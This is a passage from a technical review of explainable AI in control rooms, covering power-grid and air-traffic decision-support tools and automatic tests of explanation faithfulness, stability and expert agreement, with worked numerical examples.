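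A recommended action is also harder to score than an alarm. The SWaT log records the component behind each attack, but in a power grid several actions may solve the same problem, and two good operators may prefer different ones.

Timing complicates the choice further. In an example from *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020), an operator starts watching a grid with two areas at 7:00. Forecasts show that an incident around 9:00 could cause overloads in one area, where three corrective actions are available. Another incident, around 8:30, could hit the other area, where the operator has only one preventive action and a couple of minutes to take it. Even good explanations of each separate action wouldn't show the operator which problem to deal with first. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe a useful figure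 for this, the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Slow actions therefore require earlier decisions.

### A small grid case

In this invented example, four parallel lines carry 280 MW from a windy region to a city. Each line can carry 100 MW, so its load in megawatts equals its loading in percent. The forecast puts line A at 112% at 18:00. An AI recommends splitting busbar 1, a conductor that joins several lines inside a substation, so that some of the power takes another route.

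| Plan | Line A | Line B | Line C | Line D | Highest loading if any one line then fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 112% | 68% | 60% | 40% | 131% |
| Split busbar 1 | 92% | 78% | 64% | 46% | 109% |
| Split busbar 2 | 84% | 104% | 55% | 37% | 121% |
| Split busbars 1 and 3 | 95% | 72% | 65% | 48% | 99% |

A power-flow simulator calculates how power divides among the lines for a given pattern of generation, demand and switch positions. It can check some of the claims that an explanation of the AI's advice might contain:

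| Claim | What a simulator can check |
|---|---|
| Line A will reach 112% if nobody acts | The loading that follows from the forecast, but not the forecast itself |
| The split brings line A down to 92% | All of it |
| The split overloads no other line | All of it: the next highest loading is 78% |
| The grid can then survive the loss of a line | All of it, and the claim is false |
| This is the best plan | Only how it compares with the other simulated plans, under stated priorities |
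| The AI chose the plan because of line A | Nothing, because this is a claim about the model |

Splitting busbar 1 takes 20 MW off line A and adds 10, 4 and 6 MW to the other three lines. The operator can check without a simulator that these increases total 20 MW, since the other lines must carry the power that line A no longer does. An explanation that showed less power on line A and no change on the other lines would have to be wrong.

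The comparison also explains why one action might be chosen over another. Splitting busbar 2 relieves line A more but overloads line B. Splitting busbars 1 and 3 leaves line A slightly more heavily loaded, but the grid could then lose any one line without an overload, which grid operators typically plan for. An explanation that mentioned only the fall from 112% to 92% would be accurate but would still lead the operator to choose the weaker plan. The simulator can't judge whether the extra safety justifies the extra switching.

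A model could also recommend a good action for a bad reason, perhaps because that busbar was often split in its training data. Its developers need to know this, but for the operator at 17:45, the simulated consequences are more useful than the model's reasons.

The simulator can also miss voltage problems, because many tools search for plans with DC power flow, a fast approximation that leaves them out. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, reviewed such tools and described searching with DC power flow and then checking the results with the full AC calculation as a mature method. An operator should be able to see which calculation produced the 92%.

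### Advice written by language models

Simulated checks are especially important when a language model proposes the action. *FLARE* (2026) tested language models on restoring power to a local distribution network and checked every proposal with a full power-flow calculation. The check rejected 15,706 proposals, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe and 8,165 involved overheated equipment. No unsafe action went through. The models included small open ones such as Llama 8B and Qwen 14B. Stronger models might well do better, but a grid operator would still want the check.

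The simulator's results can then serve as the explanation. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) gives an example in which the system recommends reconnecting three loads in a certain order. The explanation is that the plan restores one critical load, causes no overloads or voltage violations, and has the highest weighted score of the candidate plans. An engineer can recompute each of these results, although the score depends on the weights someone chose for the loads.

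*RestoreBench* (2026) uses two language models. The first diagnoses the problem and proposes an action. The second previews an action on an isolated copy of the grid and may choose a different one if the evidence doesn't support the proposal. This is a sensible precaution, but if the second model chooses a different action, the first model's diagnosis may no longer explain it, so an operator would need the second model's report.

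An explanation's wording is harder to check than its numbers. *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026) compares a language model's reasons with reasons written by people. The model's text passes if it identifies the same priority zone or the same budget allocation logic as the human text, and adds no unsupported equipment numbers or budget figures. This test catches invented details, but a text can pass by naming the right zone without giving the right reason for its priority.

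According to *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), language-model explanations of an energy grid agent can be well formed but wrong. The researchers found the errors by comparing the explanations with the known facts. They assume such explanations would mislead an operator but did not test this, and suggest that a study with even ten participants looking for corrupted explanations would be informative.

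### Offering several plans

An assistant can also show several plans and let the operator choose. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) demonstrated an early version that suggested switching actions and their likely results in under a second.

GridOptions, used at the Dutch and German grid operator TenneT, is one of the first AI tools of its kind in a real control room. It looks up to 24 hours ahead for congestion (lines that would carry too much power) and proposes ways to reconfigure substations. The original paper, *GridOptions Tool*, explains that the search weighs physical security against the complexity of the plan. Operators first see the forecast with no new action, then compare the proposed plans, and can open a drawing of the exact switching steps.

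In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, who are senior operators. Each worked through 11 sub-tasks in the control room without failing any. Four operators needed no help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. Task success averaged 90 out of 100. The operators' trust score was lower, at 69.2, which the researchers call moderate.

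Three of the operators then carried out freer tasks while the researchers recorded them. The operators rated usability at 91.7 and workload at 0. These ratings are probably too favorable, because the researchers had chosen two of the three for their excellent results in the first round, to keep unfamiliarity with the tool from affecting the scores. All three worked almost exactly as the designers expected, but they sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew the switching steps. Skipping it saves time, but an operator could then miss an unfamiliar step in an otherwise familiar plan.

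The study gives good evidence that the operators could use the tool, but not that they would notice bad advice, because it included no situations in which the AI's solution was less than ideal, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. The tool's designers argue that presenting evidence for and against several plans reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

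GridOptions also limits its explanations of why not to choose another plan to plans it generated itself. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues recommend letting operators enter their own plans and compare them with the AI's. They also suggest alerting operators when the tool recommends an action for the first time. Mussi and colleagues argue more broadly that simple explanations require blind trust, and that operators should be able to explore the system instead. Operators who can test their own ideas in the simulator need to trust the AI only for the forecast.

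How much exploration is possible depends on the time available. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, held two think-aloud sessions with TenneT operators and designed a different way of working for each time frame:

- In real time, the operator restricts the search, for instance to one region and five minutes of computing, and needs a single plan that works.
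- During the day, the operator compares the cost and risk of several plans, and the system warns when a plan's limits are exceeded.
- A day ahead, weather forecasts may disagree, so the operator tests whether a plan made for one forecast also works under another.

These design proposals still need testing with operators. In the small grid case, the useful explanation a day ahead might be that splitting busbar 1 helps under every wind forecast. By 17:45, the operator mainly needs the loadings.

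Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss grid operator, describes how it turned a decision-support tool into an autopilot that selects and activates balancing power without waiting for an operator. The team brought it into service between January and May 2025 and aimed to maximize its usage rate. A high usage rate shows that staff accept the tool, but not that they could recognize a bad decision.

### Showing controllers what an agent is reacting to

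Air traffic controllers issue clearances, which are instructions such as a new heading or altitude. Project Bluebird is developing software agents that could propose clearances to controllers. Its partners are the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes preliminary work for the project in which controllers thought aloud while watching two agents manage simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and decides one clearance at a time, while Falcon optimizes the plans of all the aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display circled the "relevant" traffic (the other aircraft constraining its path), listed recent clearances and, for Falcon, drew the planned routes.

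For Hawk, an aircraft is relevant if it risks coming closer than the permitted minimum of 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The circles therefore reflect the agent's own rule, which makes them more faithful than an attribution computed afterwards. They let controllers diagnose a specific mistake. Hawk had marked a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate, two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart would take 25 minutes to reach the 5-mile minimum. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious.

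The controllers could not explain every action. For example, Hawk kept steering one aircraft that they thought should have been back on its own navigation, and the display did not show why. Falcon's full plans were useful but took more effort to interpret. One controller saw advantages and drawbacks in both displays.

Seeing an agent's reasoning didn't automatically increase controllers' trust. One controller described growing more negative about an agent that repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe and still fail to win controllers' trust if it falls short of their professional standards. The display was useful here because it let controllers lower their trust for a reason they could state. But the paper doesn't report how many controllers took part, and they were watching the traffic without having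 to control it. Under a real workload, they might not have had time to think about details such as the 12 knots.

### Replaying a decision

Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe another Bluebird agent, Mallard, which keeps a record of how it reached each plan. Mallard is designed for airspace with fixed parallel lanes. It works in a loop:

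1. It simulates the next hour of traffic, including changes in wind, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes without radio contact.
2. It takes the earliest predicted conflict and classifies it by the two aircraft's relative altitude changes, headings and speeds.
3. It traces the conflict back to the planned action that caused it.
4. It tries a remedy from a ranked list, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes or making one descend.
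5. It simulates all the traffic again. If a new conflict appears, it deals with that too, or goes back and tries the next remedy.

A replayable history links each conflict to its class, the chosen remedy and the resulting change of plan. In one example, the display shows that an aircraft will descend through another's altitude in about 13 minutes, and the controller can move along a timeline to watch it happen. Many planned actions depend on conditions instead of clock times. For example, an aircraft returns to its route once the two aircraft are more than 5 nautical miles apart, so the explanation of what happens next still holds if the wind delays a flight.

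The history can only partly explain why Mallard didn't choose another plan, because Mallard accepts the first safe plan it finds. If it rejected a higher-ranked remedy, the simulation can show the conflict that remedy would have caused. But Mallard often never tried the lower-ranked remedies a controller might ask about, so it would be misleading to display the chosen plan as the best one.

Kent and colleagues propose showing the full history for training and review, and a much simpler live display with planned routes, upcoming clearances and alerts. This division makes sense because controllers have so little time. Active controllers and instructors who walked through example scenarios found that the agent's logic broadly resembled their own. The researchers have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet tested how well they work with controllers.

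### Explaining a learned policy

Hawk and Mallard have rules that a display can show, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such rules. It learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and its policy, the mapping from situations to actions, is usually a neural network.

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, applied a saliency map to such an agent. It steers one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone by turning 5 degrees left, turning 5 degrees right or going straight. For each action $a$ in situation $s$, the network estimates the future reward $Q(s,a)$. The explanation is a bar chart of how strongly each input affects the highest estimate:

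$$g_i = \left|\frac{\partial}{\partial s_i}\max_a Q(s,a)\right|$$

In the flight the researchers show, the bars for the no-fly zone's coordinates peaked as the aircraft passed the zone, and the bar for the target dominated near the end. They interpret this as the agent shifting its priority from safety to reaching its destination.

The chart supports less than that. Its formula explains how good the situation is, not why one turn is better than another. Suppose the estimates for turning left and right are

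$$Q_{\text{left}} = -2d + z, \qquad Q_{\text{right}} = -2d - z$$

where $d$ is the distance to the target and $z$ is how far the zone lies to the right. If $z$ is positive, the agent turns left. The chart gives distance a bar of 2 and the zone a bar of 1, although distance lowers both estimates equally and has no effect on the choice. The gradient of the difference $Q_{\text{left}} - Q_{\text{right}}$ gives 0 and 2, which answers the controller's question.

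The zone also stayed in the same place throughout the experiment. Because the network was never trained with the zone elsewhere, its sensitivity to the zone's coordinates has little meaning. The experiment is an early demonstration of the technique. It involved no controllers, and steering a single aircraft around a fixed circle is much simpler than managing a busy sector.

Another approach is to approximate the agent's policy with a small decision tree that people can read. Researchers run the trained agent through many simulated situations, record its choices, and train the tree to imitate them. They usually measure success by the share of situations in which the tree and the agent choose the same action. A high share can be deceptive, because if 2% of situations are dangerous, the tree could differ from the agent in all of them and still agree 98% of the time. Rudin's advice about readable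 models applies here too. If the tree performs as well as the agent, it should replace the agent.

AI4REALNET, an EU research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, is working on imitation learning and on hybrids of reinforcement learning and decision trees. Its progress report, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, states that the hybrids are more interpretable and that one imitation agent outperformed standard deep reinforcement learning. But imitation helps explain a system only if people can understand the model that imitates it. The project's SoftGNN agent, for example, is a graph neural network and would need its own explanation.

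### How controllers learn when to trust a tool

Controllers already work with imperfect software. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed work in two UK operations rooms and in training simulators. They also talked with instructors and with 12 controllers, for about an hour each with the controllers. One controller recalled a conflict-warning tool that was wrong about at least half of the conflicts it predicted, so the skill was in weeding those out. Another estimated that a tool was right about 90% of the time and had learned where to be careful with the rest.

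Procter and Rouncefield call these patterns "trust contours". Controllers trust a tool in some situations and not in others, and they adjust these boundaries through experience and by sharing tips with colleagues. Different shift teams use the same tool in different ways. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool doesn't have to be perfect, but controllers must be able to recognize where it is weak.

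An explanation can help with this if it shows which features of a situation tend to precede the tool's mistakes. The circles around relevant aircraft did so when they revealed Hawk's caution about slow catch-ups. A single trust score would hide what controllers know about when the tool fails, since a controller who trusts it completely in one situation and not at all in another might give it the same average rating as someone who is unsure in both. An update to the agent may also change when it makes mistakes, which would make some of the controllers' experience out of date.

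The study covers existing tools and relies on what controllers do and report, so it can't show which explanations would speed up the learning. It does suggest that a one-afternoon test is too short.

### AI4REALNET's indicators and test environments

AI4REALNET has the most extensive plan for testing advice of this kind. CORDIS lists 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, which cover people's trust, workload and experience of the tools as well as technical performance. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* organizes the work into two validation campaigns. The tests use three open simulators: Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. Other researchers can use these simulators to repeat a test on the same scenario, which is almost impossible with a real control room.

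The project also includes software that disturbs the AI, for example by imitating a cyberattack or an equipment failure. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) uses these "perturbation agents" to measure how well advice on grid congestion withstands disturbances. The same disturbances could also be used to test explanations. If the software falsified the loading of line A, an evaluator could check whether the explanation helped the operator notice that the recommended split was based on a false reading.

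*AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) presents the project's platform, which combines an explainability dashboard with a function that tries to predict when an AI agent will fail. Reliable warnings would give operators some of what controllers now learn from experience. To judge the warnings, evaluators would need to know how early they come and how many are false. The progress report gives no scores for the quality of explanations, and the project runs until March 2027.

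## Automatic tests of faithfulness, stability and expert agreement

Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Developers need a way to choose between methods, but trials with operators are slow and expensive. Automatic scoring needs no human subjects and can cover thousands of explanations overnight. Several automatic scores are useful, but some measure much less than their names suggest.

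### Deletion and insertion

If an explanation names the readings that raised an alarm, returning those readings to normal should lower the anomaly score. In the deletion test, the evaluator replaces the top-ranked reading with its baseline value, then the top two, and so on, and averages the resulting scores. Insertion works in the opposite direction: it starts from a normal plant and puts in the actual readings in ranked order. With $d$ readings, anomaly score $s$, actual state $x$ and baseline $b$:

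$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} s\bigl(x \text{ with top } k \to b\bigr), \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} s\bigl(b \text{ with top } k \to x\bigr)$$

A good ranking should make the score fall early in the deletion test and rise early in the insertion test, giving a low deletion average and a high insertion average. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), Petsiuk and colleagues popularized both tests for images.

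In the three-reading tank example, the anomaly score is 16 after the controller reacts to the false level, and the level and the inflow each have a Shapley value of 8. Deletion distinguishes them, because restoring the level cuts the score to 4, while restoring the inflow cuts it only to 8. The table shows all the steps of both tests.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Average (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Average (higher is better) |
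|---|---|---|---|---|
| level, inflow, pump | 4, 4, 0 | 2.7 | 4, 20, 16 | 13.3 |
| inflow, level, pump | 8, 4, 0 | 4.0 | 8, 20, 16 | 14.7 |

The deletion test gives a better score to the ranking that puts the false reading first, and the insertion test to the one that puts the accurate inflow sensor first. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals are a general problem. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which apply the ideas of deletion and insertion to a short list of inputs, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

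Shanklin and colleagues attribute the problem to ambiguity in what an explanation means. "The level sensor matters" could mean that the alarm depends on that sensor's reading (tested by deletion) or that the reading is enough to cause the alarm (tested by insertion). They conclude that the choice of test should depend on how people will use the explanation. An operator about to send someone to a component wants to know whether fixing it would clear the alarm, so deletion seems the closer match.

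### States the plant cannot reach

Restoring the level removes the 2 that the attacker added, so it produces the plant's true state at that moment. Restoring the inflow alone produces an impossible state, with normal flow through a pump that the controller has turned down.

The tank's formula returns 8 for this impossible state. A neural network trained on normal operation had no similar examples in its training data, so its score could be almost anything. If the score falls sharply, the inflow sensor looks more important than it is, and if it rises, a correct ranking looks bad.

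This problem is worse when the readings form a time series. Suppose an attacker freezes a level sensor, and the explanation highlights five of the 50 past readings in the detector's window. If the evaluator replaces only those five with the average level, the water level appears to jump within a second and then jump back, and the detector may well raise its score because of the jumps.

Interventional Shapley values don't provide an independent check on deletion tests, because both use the same impossible states. When a SHAP ranking does well in a deletion test, part of the agreement may reflect how the model behaves in situations that never occur.

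The replacement value also affects the result. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tried zeros, local averages, random noise and other replacements on four public time-series datasets, with two kinds of neural network and five attribution methods. Zeros and local averages often gave the clearest results, but noise sometimes did better, and the best choice could change with the network even on the same data. The tests also worked better for some predicted classes than for others. Baer and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to associate a value such as zero with one class, so that inserting zeros strengthens the prediction the evaluator is trying to weaken. Many values in plant data could have this effect. For example, a flow of zero usually means that a pump is off.

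To control for the damage that any replacement does, Baer and colleagues use a degradation score, which compares deletion from the top of the ranking with deletion from the bottom:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(q^{\text{bottom}}_i - q^{\text{top}}_i\bigr)$$

Here $q_i$ is the model's output after $i$ of the $m$ steps. This is a sensible control, but for the tank it gives both rankings in the table 5.3, which removes the useful difference between them. Deleting from the bottom leaves the top-ranked readings in place, as insertion does, so the differences in how the two tests score the rankings cancel out.

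Baer and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty when results differ between classes. If a method scores 1 on one class and 0 on the other, the penalty lowers its average from 0.5 to 0. For a plant, reporting the deletion score separately for each kind of attack or fault would be simpler and probably more informative.

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) used artificial time series with a known informative stretch. It warns that deletion-type scores may not reflect whether an attribution finds that stretch. This is a good reason not to treat a deletion score as a substitute for testing on known causes. The scores could still be right, though, because a model may legitimately rely on only part of the stretch, as the paper notes.

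### Making the replacements realistic

The most direct remedy is to use replacements that could really occur. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills the removed parts of photographs with realistic content instead of leaving them blank. Its rankings of explanation methods agreed better with people's preferences, although that is evidence more of plausibility than of faithfulness.

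*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) replaces suspicious moments in a sound recording with the detector's own reconstruction of them. For the tank, this means replacing a reading with the detector's prediction. Replacing the false level with its predicted value of −2 cuts the score from 16 to 0. The inflow already matches its prediction, so replacing it changes nothing. When the attacker falsifies the inflow instead, ranking by prediction error produces a tie, but this method identifies the inflow. Replacing the inflow cuts the score from 8 to 0, while replacing the level cuts it only to 4.

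This remedy can't test the pump command, which the tank's detector doesn't predict. It also favors explanations that rank sensors by prediction error, because each replacement removes the error that produced the ranking.

Another approach is to change the model. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-ranked inputs from the data, retrained the model, and found that several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings. In a plant, however, a retrained model could infer a missing level from the flows, which would make the level look unimportant. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model to handle inputs with gaps before the removal tests, which takes less computation than retraining. Both methods test a different model from the one that raised the alarm.

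Evaluators can also keep the ordinary deletion test and measure how unusual its altered inputs are. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) estimates how likely each altered series would be among the original data, and how much the altered series as a group differ from the originals. These measures are harder to apply to anomaly detection because the unaltered input is already unusual.

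An evaluator could use process rules to discard every replacement that breaks a rule the original readings obeyed. The false level already breaks the rule that level follows inflow. Restoring the inflow breaks a second rule, that inflow follows the pump command, so that replacement would be discarded, while restoring the level breaks no new rule and would be kept. The evaluator could also report how many replacements are left, because the deletion score doesn't mean much if there are few.

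### Surrogate fidelity

Surrogate fidelity measures how well the simple model $g$ that LIME fits near the alarm matches the detector's scores:

$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \pi_n\bigl(s(z_n)-g(z_n)\bigr)^2}{\sum_n \pi_n\bigl(s(z_n)-\bar{s}\bigr)^2}$$

The $z_n$ are random points around the actual readings, $\pi_n$ gives nearer points more weight, and $\bar{s}$ is the average score. A value of 1 means the simple model reproduces the detector exactly at those points.

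A low fidelity is a useful warning, because slopes from a line that doesn't fit are not worth reading. A high fidelity is less reassuring, because the evaluator can raise it just by looking at a smaller neighbourhood, even if the explanation stays the same. In the tank before the controller reacts, suppose the points scatter around each reading with standard deviation $\sigma$ and have equal weights. With no penalty on the slopes, the fidelity is $8/(8+5\sigma^2)$, which is 0.99 for $\sigma=0.1$, 0.62 for $\sigma=1$ and 0.29 for $\sigma=2$. In all three cases the explanation is a slope of 4 for the level and −4 for the inflow.

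### A fidelity of 1.00

In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) trained a neural network to detect power system faults from three currents and three voltages. They reported a fidelity of 1.00 and a stability of 0.998 for the network's SHAP explanations, and concluded that the framework is accurate and consistent enough for safety-critical monitoring.

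They computed fidelity as

$$\text{Fidelity}_{\text{SHAP}} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}\bigl(f(X),\ \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i(X)\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(X)\bigr)}$$

where $f(X)$ is the model's output, $\phi_0$ is its average output and $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of input $i$. The score is 1 if the Shapley values and the average add up to the output. But Shapley values add up by construction. Sarpong and Commey call this property completeness and stress that such a claim is a theorem about the method, which no dataset can confirm or refute. A fidelity of 1.00 therefore shows that the software did its sums correctly.

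A wrong explanation can pass the same test. In the tank, the Shapley values of 8, 8 and 0 add up to 16, but an explanation that assigned all 16 to the pump would have the same total. Shuffling the six values among the currents and voltages would leave the fidelity at 1.00.

Nanduri and colleagues know about the property and present the score as a check on how closely the software approximates true Shapley values. The score is a weak check even of that, because an approximation can divide the correct total wrongly among the inputs. There is also little need to approximate, because six inputs have only 64 subsets to evaluate.

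Two of the paper's cases illustrate the limits of the score. One verdict is correct and the other incorrect, and in both the contributions correctly add up to the drop in output from an average of 0.445 to about 0, which means no fault. A faithful explanation of a wrong verdict should add up to that verdict, but an engineer can't tell from the total whether the explanation attributes the verdict to the right voltage.

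The paper's second task was predicting the energy use of buildings. SHAP explanations had a fidelity of 0.998 for a neural network and 0.999 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The network's explanation ranked building type first, while the forest's ranked floor area first. Each may describe its own model correctly. But the network accounted for only 67% of the variation in energy use and the forest for 70%, so the near-perfect fidelity of their explanations is weak evidence of what determines a building's consumption.

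### Stability

For stability, Nanduri and colleagues changed each input slightly, recomputed the Shapley values and compared the difference with the size of the originals:

$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}$$

This score can at least be low. It was 0.998 for the fault network but only 0.719 for the building network, compared with 0.982 for the building forest. However, the definition doesn't specify how small the change should be, and for any smooth model a small enough change will bring the score close to 1. In a plant, the natural choice is a change the size of each sensor's ordinary noise.

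Nanduri and colleagues attribute the lower building score partly to small variations in influential inputs such as building type. But building type is a category, so it can't change slightly, just as a valve with two states can't open by 1%. Evaluators should either leave such inputs unchanged or switch them to another value, and treat a switch as a different situation.

Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues, in *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, use a stricter version based on the worst case among nearby points:

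$$\mu_S = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert}$$

Lower values are better here, although the paper also calls the measure stability. Readers comparing papers need to check whether higher or lower values are better for each score.

Because LIME samples at random, Nanduri and colleagues test it by repeating the explanation of the same input $K=10$ times and measuring how far the slopes $w^k$ stray from their average $\bar{w}$:

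$$\text{Stability}_{\text{LIME}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\lVert w^k-\bar{w}\rVert}{\lVert\bar{w}\rVert}$$

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) also uses ten runs but averages the correlations between them.

Stability scores from repeated runs can be too low when sensors duplicate each other. Suppose LIME gives one of two flow meters on the same pipe a slope of 4 in half the runs, and gives the other meter that slope in the rest. The stability score is then 0, even though the maintenance engineer would go to the same pipe every time. Adding up the attributions of sensors at the same location before computing the score would fix this.

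A stable explanation can also be consistently wrong. A chart that showed the drifting conductivity sensor AIT201 as the cause of every alarm would be perfectly stable. But the tank's Shapley values should change when the controller reacts, because the readings and the score have changed. Stability is therefore best used to reject explanations that depend on chance, and is a poor basis for choosing among the rest.

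### Sparsity and computing time

Operators have little time for each alarm, so short explanations are an advantage. The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of inputs with a non-zero score. Jakubowski and colleagues use entropy, which also takes account of how evenly the explanation divides the blame:

$$\mu_C = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} P_i \ln P_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

The result is 0 if one sensor has all the blame and about 3.7 if 42 sensors share it equally. For the tank, Shapley values of 8, 8 and 0 give 0.69. An explanation that named one sensor at random would also score a perfect 0, so sparsity is only worth comparing among explanations that have passed other tests.

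Jakubowski and colleagues simulated a steel mill in which four pairs of rollers press a strip to the required thickness. They generated 20,000 observations of 42 variables, with 3% of the observations anomalous, and combined eight anomaly detectors with three explanation methods: SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, which are small changes that would make an observation normal. SHAP was generally the most faithful and the most stable. Most explanations were long, with entropies close to the maximum. Some SHAP explanations of motor failures were short, which is appropriate because those failures affected only one variable.

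Limiting LIME to ten variables made its explanations shorter but much less stable. Counterfactuals took longest to compute. Reducing SHAP's background sample from 100 observations to 20 cut computing time noticeably without making the explanations less faithful, which is useful where operators need explanations quickly. The timings come from a 64-core workstation, so operators should repeat them on their own hardware and check the slowest cases as well as the average.

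SHAP's lead in faithfulness deserves some suspicion. The measure was a correlation. The researchers replaced random sets $S$ of 20 variables and compared the drop in the anomaly score with the total attribution of the replaced variables:

$$\mu_F = \mathrm{corr}_S\Bigl(\textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\ \ s(x)-s(x \text{ with } S \to b)\Bigr)$$

*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) applies the same measure to security alerts. SHAP calculates its values from this kind of replacement, so the test resembles SHAP's own procedure. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, with one weighting of the sets, choosing the short list with the highest correlation is the same as choosing the largest Shapley values. The steel mill study used a different weighting, so SHAP was not guaranteed to win, but the test still gave it an advantage.

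In the tank example, if the evaluator replaces one reading at a time, the Shapley explanation, which ranks the level and the inflow equally, has a correlation of 0.97. An explanation that correctly identifies only the level has a correlation of 0.69. The Shapley explanation describes the detector better but the attack less well, so an evaluator who wants to find the cause shouldn't choose an explanation by this score.

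The steel mill study computed explanations only for the real anomalies, on the grounds that explanations of normal observations would have no practical use. But its best detector had a precision of 0.76, so about a quarter of its alarms were false. Operators would see explanations for those alarms too, and would need them to dismiss the alarms quickly.

### Agreement with attack knowledge bases

The scores so far compare an explanation with the model. Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025), in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, compare it with what security experts know about an attack. They start from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods and a companion catalogue of defences called D3FEND. From these they derive a reference set $F$ of the network features that should matter for each type of attack. If $E$ is the explanation's list of top features,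 then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2\,|E \cap F|}{|E|+|F|}$$

For example, suppose an explanation lists five features and the reference set has four. If three features are on both lists, precision is 3/5 (0.60), recall is 3/4 (0.75), and F1 is 6/9 (0.67).

Alquliti and colleagues computed SHAP explanations for three intrusion detectors trained on CICIDS2017, a public dataset of ordinary network traffic. The table gives precision, recall and F1, averaged over attack types.

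| Detector | Top 5 features | Top 40 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.09 / 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.63 / 0.19 |
| Deep neural network | 0.30 / 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.17 / 0.70 / 0.27 |
| CNN-BiLSTM (a network that also models sequences) | 0.17 / 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.20 / 0.82 / 0.32 |

Alquliti and colleagues conclude that the two neural networks' explanations are better aligned with security knowledge, and that the deep neural network is best for short lists. But all the short-list scores are low. The dataset has about 80 features, so a random list of five would contain about 6% of any reference set on average, and the random forest's recall of 0.04 is no better than that. The longer lists' high recall is partly due to their length, since a random list of 40 would contain about half the reference set.

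The reference sets are part of the problem. For two attack types, infiltration and bots, the procedure found no expected features, so every explanation scored zero however good it was. Alquliti and colleagues accept that the sets may need refining with user feedback. They also average scores only over attacks that the detector classified correctly, so false alarms don't count.

The main difficulty is that the formulas use no information about the model. Suppose a detector has learned to recognize an attack by an irrelevant detail of the recording, such as an unusual port number the researchers happened to use. A faithful explanation would rank the port first. If only one of its five features were in the reference set of four, its F1 would be 0.22. The explanation in the worked case would score 0.67 even if the model used none of the three matching features. A program that printed the reference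 set plus one other feature, without any access to the model, would score 0.89.

An analyst would probably find the unfaithful explanation more convincing, and the developer would lose the chance to discover that the detector relies on a quirk. A deletion test could expose the problem, because changing the three matching features would not change the model's output.

Alignment is more useful as a test of the model than of the explanation once other evidence shows that the explanation is faithful. Low alignment then suggests either that the model has learned something it shouldn't have or that the reference set is incomplete, and both are worth investigating. The random forest may have used different features from those the experts expected.

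### Language models as judges

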